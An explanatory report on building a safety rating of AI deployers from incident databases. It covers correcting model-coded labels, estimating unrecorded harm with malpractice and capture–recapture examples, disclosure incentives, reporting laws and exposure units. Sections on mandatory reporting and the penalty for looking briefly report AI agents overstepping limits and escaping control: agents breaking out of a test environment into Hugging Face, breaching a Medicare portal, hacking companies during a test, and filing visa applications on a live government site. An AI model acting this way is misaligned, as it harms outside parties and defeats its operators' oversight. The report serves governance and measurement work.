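Their explanation of the correction's direction is confusing. They write that categories with low precision get "large upward corrections", but low precision on its own lowers the corrected count. If 13 of 100 labels are correct, the true count is above 100 only if recall is also below 13%. Elsewhere they compare the method to subtracting two pounds from the reading of a scale that reads heavy, which fits the formula.

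Any large upward corrections probably come from recall. For 16 of the 20 categories, Lambros and Wilson had no direct measurement of recall or precision among the AIAAIC incidents, so they assumed averages of around 1% for recall and 50% for precision. In the simple formula, those averages multiply a count by about 50, so a category with 10 AIAAIC labels would have about 500 true incidents, although the analysis contains only 342 AIAAIC records. Their full model is more complicated and need not produce such a figure, but an assumption this strong can easily outweigh the data. If nobody has measured recall for a deployer, it is therefore better to publish no corrected count for it.

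### Combining model labels with a random human sample

Other methods correct the total without estimating precision and recall separately. In *prediction-powered inference*, the model codes every record and people code a random sample. The average difference between the human and model labels in the sample then corrects the model's result for the whole database. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives a general formula, whose simplest version is:

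> corrected average = model's average over all records + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

A model might flag 400 of 2,000 records about hospitals as involving physical harm. A person then codes a random sample of 200 records and finds harm in 46, while the model flagged 40 of the same 200. The model has undercounted by 6 in 200, or 3 percentage points, which is 60 incidents in the full set, so the corrected total is 460. This correction works even if the model is biased, because a random sample shows on average how large the bias is.

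The model's labels still make the estimate more precise. If the person and the model disagree on 14 of the 200 records, the 95% interval for the total is about 390 to 530. With the human labels alone, it would be about 340 to 580, and a person would have to code more than 500 records to make it as narrow.

According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), using a model's labels reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between the two sets of labels. In the hospital example, the correlation is about 0.8, so the reduction is a little over 60%. For the overreliance labels, the published figures imply a correlation of about 0.53, and the reduction would be only 28%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) warns that gains are often small in practice and that inaccurate predictions can make the results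 worse.

*Design-based supervised learning* suits a deployer rating better, because it can allow for errors that differ between groups and for samples that cover some records more heavily than others. The analyst first predicts what a human would say about each record, using the model's label and other information such as the sector or language. For each record that a person has coded, the analyst then adjusts the prediction:

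> corrected value = prediction + (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of selection

Records that nobody checked keep their prediction. Suppose the prediction for a record is 0.2, the record had a 50% chance of being selected for checking, and a person finds that it does describe one of B's incidents. Its corrected value is then 0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8. The amount above 1 accounts for similar records that nobody checked. The method in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) requires that the researcher know each record's chance of selection and that this chance never be zero.

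Giving some records a higher chance of being checked is useful because missed incidents are rare. If the model missed 18 of B's incidents among 9,000 records, a random sample of 500 would contain one of them on average. The builder could instead check every record that mentions B or its brands, half of those about an unnamed bank, and 2% of the rest. But each checked record in that last group represents about 50, so finding one missed incident there would add about that many to B's count. The bank and brand searches therefore need to be broad enough to make such a find unlikely.

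Storing the model's confidence in each label also helps. If the model assigns one record a 55% probability of belonging to B and another a 99% probability, both get the same label, but a human is more likely to reject the first label. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) shows that keeping the full set of probabilities, not just the top label, can affect how efficiently the human-coded sample corrects the results.

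These methods usually treat the human labels as correct. Chew and Williams (2026) relax that assumption in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Ordinary coders label the sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the coders' labels, which are then used to correct the model's. In experiments with simulated and partly simulated data, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the expert-reviewed records, when the coders' labels were informative. The expert can concentrate on records where coders disagree, but must also review some where they agree, because otherwise a bias shared by all the coders would affect the correction of the model's labels.

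These corrections work best for large groups such as a whole sector. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) notes that no formula shows when they beat coding more records by hand. For a deployer with a few dozen incidents, I would use the model mainly as a search tool. I would tell it to flag every record that might belong to the deployer, including doubtful ones, and have people read them all. This review removes most of the false labels, so the random sample only has to estimate how many incidents the search missed.

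### When another model gives another ranking

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often model labels lead to a wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's. Conclusions based on model labels differed from those based on human labels in about 31% of cases for the best models and about half for small models. Most of these errors were failures to detect a real difference.

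A dishonest analyst could do far more damage. Baumann and colleagues could find a "significant" difference for 94% of the hypotheses where none existed, and reverse the direction of 68% of the real differences, by choosing among the models they tested and a few rewordings of the instructions. The best current models are more accurate. But error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the threshold of significance, and comparisons between deployers with similar records will often be close to it.

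Rewording the instructions had little effect on average, accounting for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. But wording can matter a lot when the categories are unclear. In the MIT pilot, four of the eight models agreed with the experts less than chance would predict on an incident's risk level under the EU AI Act, until the team clarified the definitions. This result is uncertain because it rests on only 10 incidents.

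The same model can give different answers when it runs on different computing services. When Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec ran their model on several services, key fields matched exactly in only about 80–85% of cases, although overall accuracy changed by no more than 2–3 percentage points. Mismatches at that rate would change the coding of about two incidents for a deployer with 12.

Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec also checked whether correcting the model's errors changed their findings, using three methods including the two described above. Their main result, that judges vote less along party lines when they sit with colleagues from the other party, held under all three. A more striking result was less robust. Panels with more Democratic appointees tend to favour the weaker party in a case, and with uncorrected labels this tendency appeared to reverse when a win for the weaker party counts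 as conservative. After correction, the evidence for a reversal remained significant in only two of the versions they tried, partly because the corrected estimates depend on a much smaller set of hand-coded cases. Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off, in which corrections prevented false findings but hid many real ones. Correcting the errors in a rating will therefore leave more deployers tied.

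The builder of the rating should commit to a model, its exact version and its instructions before seeing any ranking, and store all three with every coded value. A second model from a different company should code the same records, and the builder should publish both rankings. Open-weight models have an advantage because anyone can download and keep them, so their owners can't withdraw or alter those copies between editions of the rating.

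The choice of model also creates a conflict of interest that human coders rarely have, because several companies that make the models are also deployers. The MIT tracker, for instance, has used Anthropic's models, and a rating of deployers could include Anthropic. The name-swapping test for human coders also works for models, and it is much cheaper. A model can code thousands of incidents twice, once with its maker's name and once with a competitor's, which is enough to detect even a small difference in how it treats the two companies.

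## Estimating the incidents that never reach the database

Better coding can correct only the records already in a database, and most harm from AI probably never gets recorded. Checking whether the same share of incidents goes unrecorded for every deployer requires a count of harm that doesn't start from complaints or news stories. Medical researchers have made such counts by reviewing patients' files, and their results show how much harm can be missing from a database.

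### Injured patients who never claim

Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the hospital records of about 31,000 New York patients from 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Reviewers had read the same records for *adverse events* (injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness) and judged which injuries involved negligence. Of the 280 patients with a negligent injury, 8 filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, the share who filed was 1.53%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 3.2%.

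The research project behind these figures also estimated totals for the state:

| Stage, New York, 1984 | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Hospital discharges | 2,671,863 |
| Injuries from medical care | 98,609 |
| Injuries from negligent care | 27,179 |
| Malpractice claims | 3,570 |
| Claims after a negligent injury | about 420 |

Localio and colleagues warn that dividing claims by negligent injuries overstates the chance that a victim of negligence will claim, because most claims in their sample did not involve negligence as they defined it. That division gives about one in eight, since there were 7.6 negligent injuries for every claim. The last row of the table instead applies their estimate of 1.53% to the 27,179 negligent injuries. *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* stresses the weak claims, which is in the interest of its publisher, the malpractice insurer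 The Doctors Company. It reports that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the sample's 51 claims.

Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise with almost 15,000 records from 1992. They found that 97% of patients with a negligent injury did not sue. Of the 18 patients in the sample who filed claims, 14 had suffered no discernible negligence and 10 no adverse event. Victims who did not sue were more likely to be elderly or poor than those who did. A hospital with many elderly and poor patients may therefore attract fewer claims than an equally careless hospital in a richer area.

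Even a justified claim may not lead to payment. In the later study of 1,452 closed claims, insurers paid 73% of those that involved errors. If that share also held in New York, about 1.1% of negligent injuries would have led to payment. This figure is rough because it combines studies from different decades with different definitions of error.

Claims still contain some information about negligence. According to *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem*, patients with a negligent injury are on average more than 20 times as likely to claim as other patients. In the New York sample, before weighting, 2.9% of the negligently injured filed claims, compared with 0.14% of everyone else. But the second group was so much larger that it filed 43 of the 51 claims. If the hospitals had halved their negligent injuries, the number of claims would have fallen by only about 7%. Someone who judges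 a deployer's carelessness by the complaints against it could likewise see little sign of a large improvement.

### What claims databases and courts leave out

Researchers who start from existing claims data miss further cases. The National Practitioner Data Bank, a US government register, records malpractice payments, so it leaves out claims that end without a payment. It can also miss a doctor's part in a case when the parties arrange the settlement to avoid a report that names the doctor.

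*High and low-risk specialties experience with the U.S. medical malpractice system* shows how many claims a register of payments would miss. It uses 142,336 closed claims that insurers had pooled through their trade association. In specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, such as surgery and obstetrics, 33% of claims led to payment, compared with 28% in lower-risk specialties, such as family medicine. If each group had 100 claims, the register would list 18% more claims for the high-risk group (33 compared with 28), only because it omits unpaid claims.

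The insurers' pool does include unpaid claims, but it covers only about a quarter of US malpractice claims, all from companies that chose to take part. It also has no count of the doctors in each specialty. A third source, a collection of jury verdicts, is narrower still, since only 6–7% of the pooled claims went to trial. Jury awards are also much higher than the average settlement. None of these databases includes patients who never filed a claim.

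In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why the disputes that reach a verdict are unusual. Suppose a claim is worth $100,000 if the plaintiff wins, and a trial costs each side $10,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff should accept anything above $80,000 and the defendant should pay up to $100,000, so both would gain by settling between those amounts. With these costs, a trial makes sense only when the plaintiff's estimate of that chance is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

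Such disagreements are most common in close cases, so Priest and Klein's model predicts that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials when both sides have equal amounts at stake, however careful defendants are in general. Actual win rates often differ from one half. In the pooled malpractice claims, plaintiffs probably won well under half of the trials, since 7% of claims in the high-risk specialties went to trial but only about 2% ended in payment without a settlement. Verdicts are still a poor measure of conduct because of how cases are selected for trial. A company that settles its obvious AI failures and fights the doubtful ones could have the same record in court as a much safer company.

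Many cases that judges do decide are also hard to find. In *Studying the Iceberg from Its Tip* (1990), Peter Siegelman and John Donohue compared published and unpublished employment discrimination cases from US federal trial courts. Around 80% of cases produced no published opinion, and those that did differed systematically from the rest. Anyone looking for lawsuits about AI hiring tools should therefore search both collections of opinions and court dockets, which list the cases filed. Disputes that ended before anyone sued won't appear in either.

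### From an AI failure to a database entry

For AI incidents, Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel with six filters. The hospital whose AI summary left out a drug allergy shows how they work:

1. *Detection.* Someone has to notice that the patient had a harmful reaction.
2. *Attribution.* The doctor has to trace it to the summary, and not just assume that someone misread the chart.
3. *Recording.* The hospital has to keep the faulty summary or a note about it.
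4. *Disclosure.* Someone who knows has to tell a journalist, lawyer or regulator.
5. *Capture.* A contributor or a database's software has to find the resulting article.
6. *Scope.* The event has to fit the database's definition of an incident.

Losses at these six filters compound, so modest differences between deployers can become large. If 70% of one deployer's incidents pass each filter and 50% of another's do, about 12% of the first deployer's incidents reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the second's. The first deployer would have more than seven times as many records for the same amount of harm.

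A deployer's own monitoring catches only some of its failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A deployer that gives users no easy way to complain will miss many of the failures its monitors don't catch. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), which is based on 202 coded privacy and ethics incidents, concluded that developers and users report too few incidents.

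The fifth filter depends on a small group of people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined AIID, 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, or 84%. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some search for incidents and use translation tools to find foreign ones. What these contributors read therefore influences which deployers appear in the database.

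Chatbot conversations about suicide give a sense of how many events go unrecorded. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to calculate that chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 2.4 million US conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. AIID had two individual cases for 2024 and six for 2025, plus some safety tests and general reports. The estimates are rough because they assume that other companies' chatbots respond as ChatGPT does. Most of those conversations also led to no known injury, whereas the cases that reach the news tend to be those that ended in tragedy.

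The comparison over time is more worrying for a rating. Recorded cases tripled from two to six in a year, while the estimated number of bad conversations rose only 1.7-fold. If both figures are right, the share of events that reached the database nearly doubled. With so few cases, chance could also explain the difference.

### Which harms and companies get recorded

Researchers broadly agree on the direction of the biases. Mengesha and colleagues expect the databases to include sudden, dramatic failures with English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. They contrast these with a credit model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model, so the harm would be missing from the databases. Jiao and colleagues add that slow harms, such as emotional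 dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event to report. None of the accounts in their 1,331 incidents involving children came directly from a child.

The type of failure also affects whether an incident is recorded. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) suggests that AIID may over-represent misinformation, whose makers want attention, and miss security flaws that companies fix quietly. A social network would then look worse than a software supplier with equally frequent failures. The bias may also change over time. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings more reports, but individual failures may get less coverage as the technology becomes routine.

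Most of this evidence is informed judgement, not measurement. For example, Jiao and colleagues did not code the country of each incident, so they could not show how strongly the databases favour English-speaking countries. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise say that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies but do not estimate by how much. In their data, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the incidents they could match to company filings. Heavy press coverage could explain this concentration, but so could the large number of people who use these companies' products.

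### Securities filings as a second source

Measuring what a database misses requires a second list of incidents that doesn't come from the news. Company filings seem a good candidate, since US-listed companies are legally liable for misleading statements in them. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) checked how many publicly known incidents appear in these filings.

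The researchers started with 1,389 AIID incidents from 2019 to 2026. They excluded those involving private or foreign companies, unnamed actors, or organisations they could not identify with confidence. This left 307 incidents at 21 US-listed companies. For each incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the following 12 months.

Only 4 of the 307 incidents (1.3%) were identifiable in the filings. For 3 more, the company mentioned a related lawsuit or investigation without clearly describing the incident. Filings for another 278 contained general warnings about the same kind of technology or harm, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the harm. To check their search, Chincholikar and Chawla read all the relevant filings for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed.

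Companies mostly disclosed incidents that had cost them a lot of money or led to formal legal action. The property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its driverless taxi unit Cruise. Severe harm to people did not clearly make disclosure more likely. Companies disclosed 2 of the 42 severe incidents and 4 of the 215 least serious ones, but seven disclosures in total are too few to rule out even a large effect. Companies only have to disclose what would matter to investors, so the low disclosure rate doesn't show that they broke the law.

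The study also does not show how many incidents AIID misses. To estimate that, a researcher would have to start from the filings instead, collecting AI failures from them and checking how many are in AIID. Even this would provide little information about most deployers, because 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues merged involve no company that files with the US securities regulator.

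### What mandatory reporting adds

Laws that require companies to report incidents could eventually provide a better list. So far, they mostly cover the developers of the most powerful models, and the reports go to governments:

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | No, it goes to national authorities |
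| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | No, it goes to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | Not required |
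| US federal guidance, October 2026 | Developers of advanced agents, voluntarily | A loss of control over an agent, or a near miss | None in law | No, it goes to federal agencies |

Article 73 is the only one of these rules that covers ordinary deployers such as hospitals and banks. The Act originally set it to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Anyone who plans to use the reports will need to check which dates now apply to the relevant sector. They also can't count on a public list because, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, nothing requires the authorities to combine the reports or publish them.

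California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals a model or the developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer. In summer 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, which considered the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether the AI Act required a report, since the attack caused none of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident.

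*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two US federal steps in October. A new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and asked an official to design the reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices, which define a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and getting around its operator's controls. It counts even if nobody outside the company is affected. Despite the task force's wording, Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires such reports.

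These rules add very little to a public deployer rating for now. A regulator with access to the Article 73 reports could do more, such as measure how many of the reported incidents also appear in the public databases. If some countries later publish their reports and others don't, deployers in the countries that publish will suddenly have more records. Coders should mark which records came from mandatory reports so that analysts can compare deployers with those records excluded.

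### The penalty for looking

A rating based on the number of reports gives organisations a reason not to search for their own failures. Suppose deployers A and B each have a million uses and cause 50 harmful incidents. Journalists find 10% of the incidents at each, so both start with about 5 records. A then audits its system, independently finds 60% of its incidents, and publishes them all. Together, A and the journalists find 64% of A's incidents, so A now has about 32 records while B still has about 5.

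If A uses the audit to halve its harms to 25, it will be twice as safe as B. But if auditing and press coverage stay the same, A will still have about 16 records, more than three times as many as B, and the easiest way for it to improve its rating would be to cancel the audit.

A company that never looks for incidents will have none to disclose. After the break-in at Hugging Face, developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). In October, as Hoefer recounts, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website in May and August.

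Late disclosure also temporarily lowers a company's incident count. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked for comment. A rating published during either delay would have missed the incident.

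Reporting also carries legal risks, as Hoefer notes, because a candid account of what failed and what engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours for companies that report early and honestly, and Matias and Zhang want to make reporting cheaper. A rating that punishes disclosure would work against both proposals. It could also weaken an incentive to improve safety, since Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records.

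One remedy is to rate deployers only on incidents that outsiders discovered without the deployer's help, and to list self-reported ones separately. Both companies would then have about 5 incidents before A's improvements, which is the correct comparison. After the improvements, A would have 2 or 3 and B would still have 5. The codebook needs an extra field for this, because the first source alone doesn't show whether a journalist would have found the incident anyway.

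But a deployer could exploit this rule by announcing every failure just before a journalist does. For deaths and other harms that would almost certainly have become public, it is safer to count the incident regardless of who reported it first. Less serious incidents that only an audit would find can stay out of the rating.

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, *capture–recapture*, can estimate how many incidents two databases have both missed. Suppose one database lists 60 incidents in a sector, another lists 40, and 19 are in both. Together they contain 60 + 40 − 19 = 81 different incidents.

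The first database has 19 of the second one's 40 incidents, or 47.5%. If the two lists are independent, it should have about 47.5% of all the incidents, which makes the total about 60 ÷ 0.475 = 126. Chapman's version of this estimate corrects a bias that arises with small numbers:

> estimated total = (first list + 1) × (second list + 1) ÷ (shared incidents + 1) − 1

The estimated total is 61 × 41 ÷ 20 − 1, or about 124 incidents, so about 43 would be missing from both databases. The 95% confidence interval for the total is roughly 93 to 155, and even that range assumes the databases are independent.

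AI incident databases are unlikely to meet that assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think that AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources. Suppose there were 250 incidents and newspapers covered 124 of them. If both databases drew only on the newspapers, and each picked its incidents independently of the other, lists of 60 and 40 would still share about 19. The formula would again give about 124, the number of incidents the newspapers covered. It would miss the other 126, because they had no chance of entering either list.

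The estimate falls further if both databases tend to include the same stories, or if one database's editors copy entries from the other. With 30 shared incidents, the estimate would be only about 80. It is therefore best read as a rough minimum.

Matching errors can instead raise the estimate. If software misses 5 of the 19 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 124 to 166. This could easily happen with the OECD monitor, which groups articles within a rolling four-day window and so may list later coverage of an incident as a separate event. A person should therefore check the possible matches before anyone calculates a total.

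A second list from a source other than the news is much more useful. This could be the crash reports that self-driving car companies must file with the US road safety regulator, or hospitals' internal safety reports. If the regulator's files contain 40 of a company's crashes and the public database has 19 of them, the company's recording probability is about 47.5%. This works even if the official list is incomplete, as long as the crashes on it are about as likely to make the news as the ones it leaves out.

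### How much unequal recording would reverse a ranking?

Most deployers have no such second list. An analyst can still work out how unequal the recording would have to be to change the result. Suppose two banks each make 2 million credit decisions. The first has 12 recorded incidents, or 6 per million decisions, and the second has 8, or 4 per million. Dividing each rate by a possible recording probability gives the harm rate it implies:

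| Recording probability, first bank | Recording probability, second bank | Implied harms per million, first bank | Implied harms per million, second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 30 | 20 |
| 30% | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| 40% | 20% | 15 | 20 |

The banks are level when the first one's recording probability is 1.5 times the second's, the same as the ratio between their recorded rates. Above that, the second bank is the riskier one. The general rule is:

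> the order reverses if the ratio of recording probabilities is greater than the ratio of recorded rates

If the first bank's incidents were 7% more likely to pass each of the six filters, its recorded rate would be 1.5 times the second's even if their true rates were equal. A bank that operates in English and publishes its complaints could easily differ that much from one that does neither. If the first bank's recorded rate were 20 times the second's, its true rate could be lower only if its incidents were more than 20 times as likely to reach the database, which is much less plausible.

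The analyst should set plausible limits for each recording probability before seeing the ranking. If those limits are 20–40% for the first bank and 10–30% for the second, the ratio of the first probability to the second could be from 0.67 to 4. That range includes 1.5, so the analyst can't tell from the data which bank is riskier.

Even a small independent list can narrow the range. Suppose a regulator has 20 confirmed incidents from each bank, and the public database includes 15 of the first bank's and 8 of the second's. The estimated recording probabilities are 75% and 40%, a ratio of about 1.9, which would reverse the banks' order. But with so few incidents, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 1.0 to 3.4, so the banks should remain unranked until someone checks more cases.

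## Measuring how much each deployer uses AI

The two banks in the last example were easy to compare because each made 2 million credit decisions. Real deployers rarely publish such figures. According to Mengesha and colleagues, data on how much people use AI systems does not exist or is not public for most types of harm. A builder has to ask each deployer for the number or estimate it. The choice of what to count can change which deployer looks safer.

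### Choosing the unit

An exposure figure should count the occasions on which the coded harm could have occurred. It should cover the same systems and the same period as the incidents, and every deployer should count in the same way. Suppose the harm is an AI summary that leaves out a drug allergy, and two hospitals have these figures for one year:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents | 12 | 9 |
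| Patients | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Summaries | 240,000 | 90,000 |
| Incidents per 10,000 patients | 6 | 3 |
| Incidents per 100,000 summaries | 5 | 10 |

Hospital A looks twice as risky as Hospital B per patient but half as risky per summary. Its patients have 12 summaries each on average, compared with 3 at B, perhaps because they stay longer. Summaries are the better unit for judging how safely each hospital uses the tool, because every summary is a chance to leave something out. Counting only summaries for patients with a drug allergy would be better still, since the others can't lead to this harm.

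Other harms need other units:

| Unit | Suitable for | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence | Some people use a system far more than others |
| Conversations | A single dangerous answer | One company's conversations may be much longer |
| Decisions | Wrongful refusals of loans or benefits | The software may decide at one bank and only advise at another |
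| Patients | Injury over a whole course of treatment | Hospitals may use AI a different number of times per patient |
| Miles | Crashes | Some roads are more dangerous than others |

### Estimating exposure and harm for chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues start by writing a precise question with four parts, which they call SORT. The *subject* is who or what is at risk, the *opportunity* is what exposes them to the harm, the *risk event* is the harm to count, and the *timeframe* is the period in which to count it. In their main example, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is the user seeking support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is the chatbot encouraging these or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year. Subject and opportunity together define the exposure, so conversations about cooking don't count toward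 it.

The framework then sorts the available evidence into four tiers:

1. An authoritative source measures the number directly, as crash filings do.
2. The analyst combines several partial sources.
3. Experts suggest a plausible range.
4. The analyst abstains, because the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

The chatbot estimates belong to the second tier. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this share to the US users of all chatbots. They estimated that there were 34 million such users a week in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025, which gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

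The harm estimates use OpenAI's published test results to estimate how often ChatGPT responded badly in such conversations. The estimated share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying these rates gives the estimates of 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations. Exposure tripled while harm rose 1.7-fold, so the share of relevant conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about 33%.

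The incident records gave very different results. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found two matching records for 2024, which it counted as two harms. For 2025 it found 12, which it estimated represented 10,014 to 110,025 harms. Almost all of that increase came from two general reports, one about OpenAI's statement on users with suicidal thoughts and one about harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Dividing these totals by the exposure estimates would suggest that harm per conversation had risen more than 1,600-fold. The OpenAI report existed only because the company had published its own figures, which is another reason to leave general reports out of a deployer rating. In the OECD monitor, matches rose from 8 to 77, but after the team removed general reports and duplicates, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

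Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty of each estimate as a factor, *u*. They assume a 95% chance that the true value lies between the estimate divided by *u* and the estimate multiplied by *u*. They gave both harm estimates a factor of 2, so the true figure for 2025 could be anywhere from 2 million to 8 million, and both exposure estimates a factor of 1.5. A program then draws many random values from these ranges and assigns each draw to one of four categories:

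| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is within about 5% of flat, the draw is "unclassifiable". For the chatbots, the result was 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable. The unclassifiable share is high mainly because the method moves probability into that category when a trend's direction is uncertain. Without this adjustment, the same inputs would give roughly 82% for mitigating. "Mitigating" doesn't mean that less harm occurred, since the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million.

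The calculation treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of bad responses. If the number of users is wrong by the same factor in every month, the error cancels out of the harm rate. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's tests of its own models.

### Why a trend is easier than a ranking

A constant counting bias, like a constant reporting bias, doesn't affect a deployer's trend, but it can distort a ranking of deployers. Suppose hospital B's software counts every summary it generates, including those nobody opens, so its exposure figure is three times too high every year. The trend in B's incident rate will still be right, but if hospital A counts only the summaries that staff open, B will look three times as safe as it should compared with A.

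The chatbot estimates cannot be used to rank companies, because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and so would give every company the same harm rate in any given month. They could also distort the trend over time. OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so the 2025 estimate depends more on the assumption that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

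### Crash reports without mileage

Automated driving has the best exposure data of any use of AI, because miles are easy to count and at least one company publishes them. It also has mandatory incident reports. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes since 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) changed the rules from 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact. The duties are stricter for automated driving systems, which do all the driving, than for Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person watches the road:

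| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | No report |
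| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The order does not require companies to report their mileage or fleet size. NHTSA warns in *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a page that accompanies the data, that it has not adjusted the crash counts for any measure of exposure. It also explains that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to get in touch. So for Level 2 cars, even crashes per mile would partly measure how likely each manufacturer's crashes are to be recorded.

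Several organisations have asked for changes to the order. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA rejected adding mileage because the order is not meant to support "apples-to-apples" scorecards. But according to *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, an article by the law firm Honigman, the agency will consider requiring fleet numbers and mileage when it turns the order into a permanent rule.

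Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate mileage when they applied their framework to automated vehicles, because the mileage data were missing. They found 537 reported crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and estimated that the vehicles drove 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The rate of reported crashes fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. Some of this fall may be due to the amendment, because companies no longer had to report some minor crashes from mid-June 2025.

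The 2025 mileage is also uncertain. The team started from the total for Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, and scaled it up using two estimates of Waymo's share of the industry, 49% based on miles and 68% based on crash reports. Using the share of crash reports assumes that all companies crash at the same rate, which is what a comparison of companies has to test. The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 with the 49% share alone and about 7.5 with the 68% share. Both are below the 2024 rate, so the choice of share matters less for the trend than it would for a ranking of companies.

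### Waymo and human drivers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, faced the same gap. Its paper *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded events that were not crashes, did not happen on public roads or did not involve the automation, along with two that lacked a usable description, which left 736.

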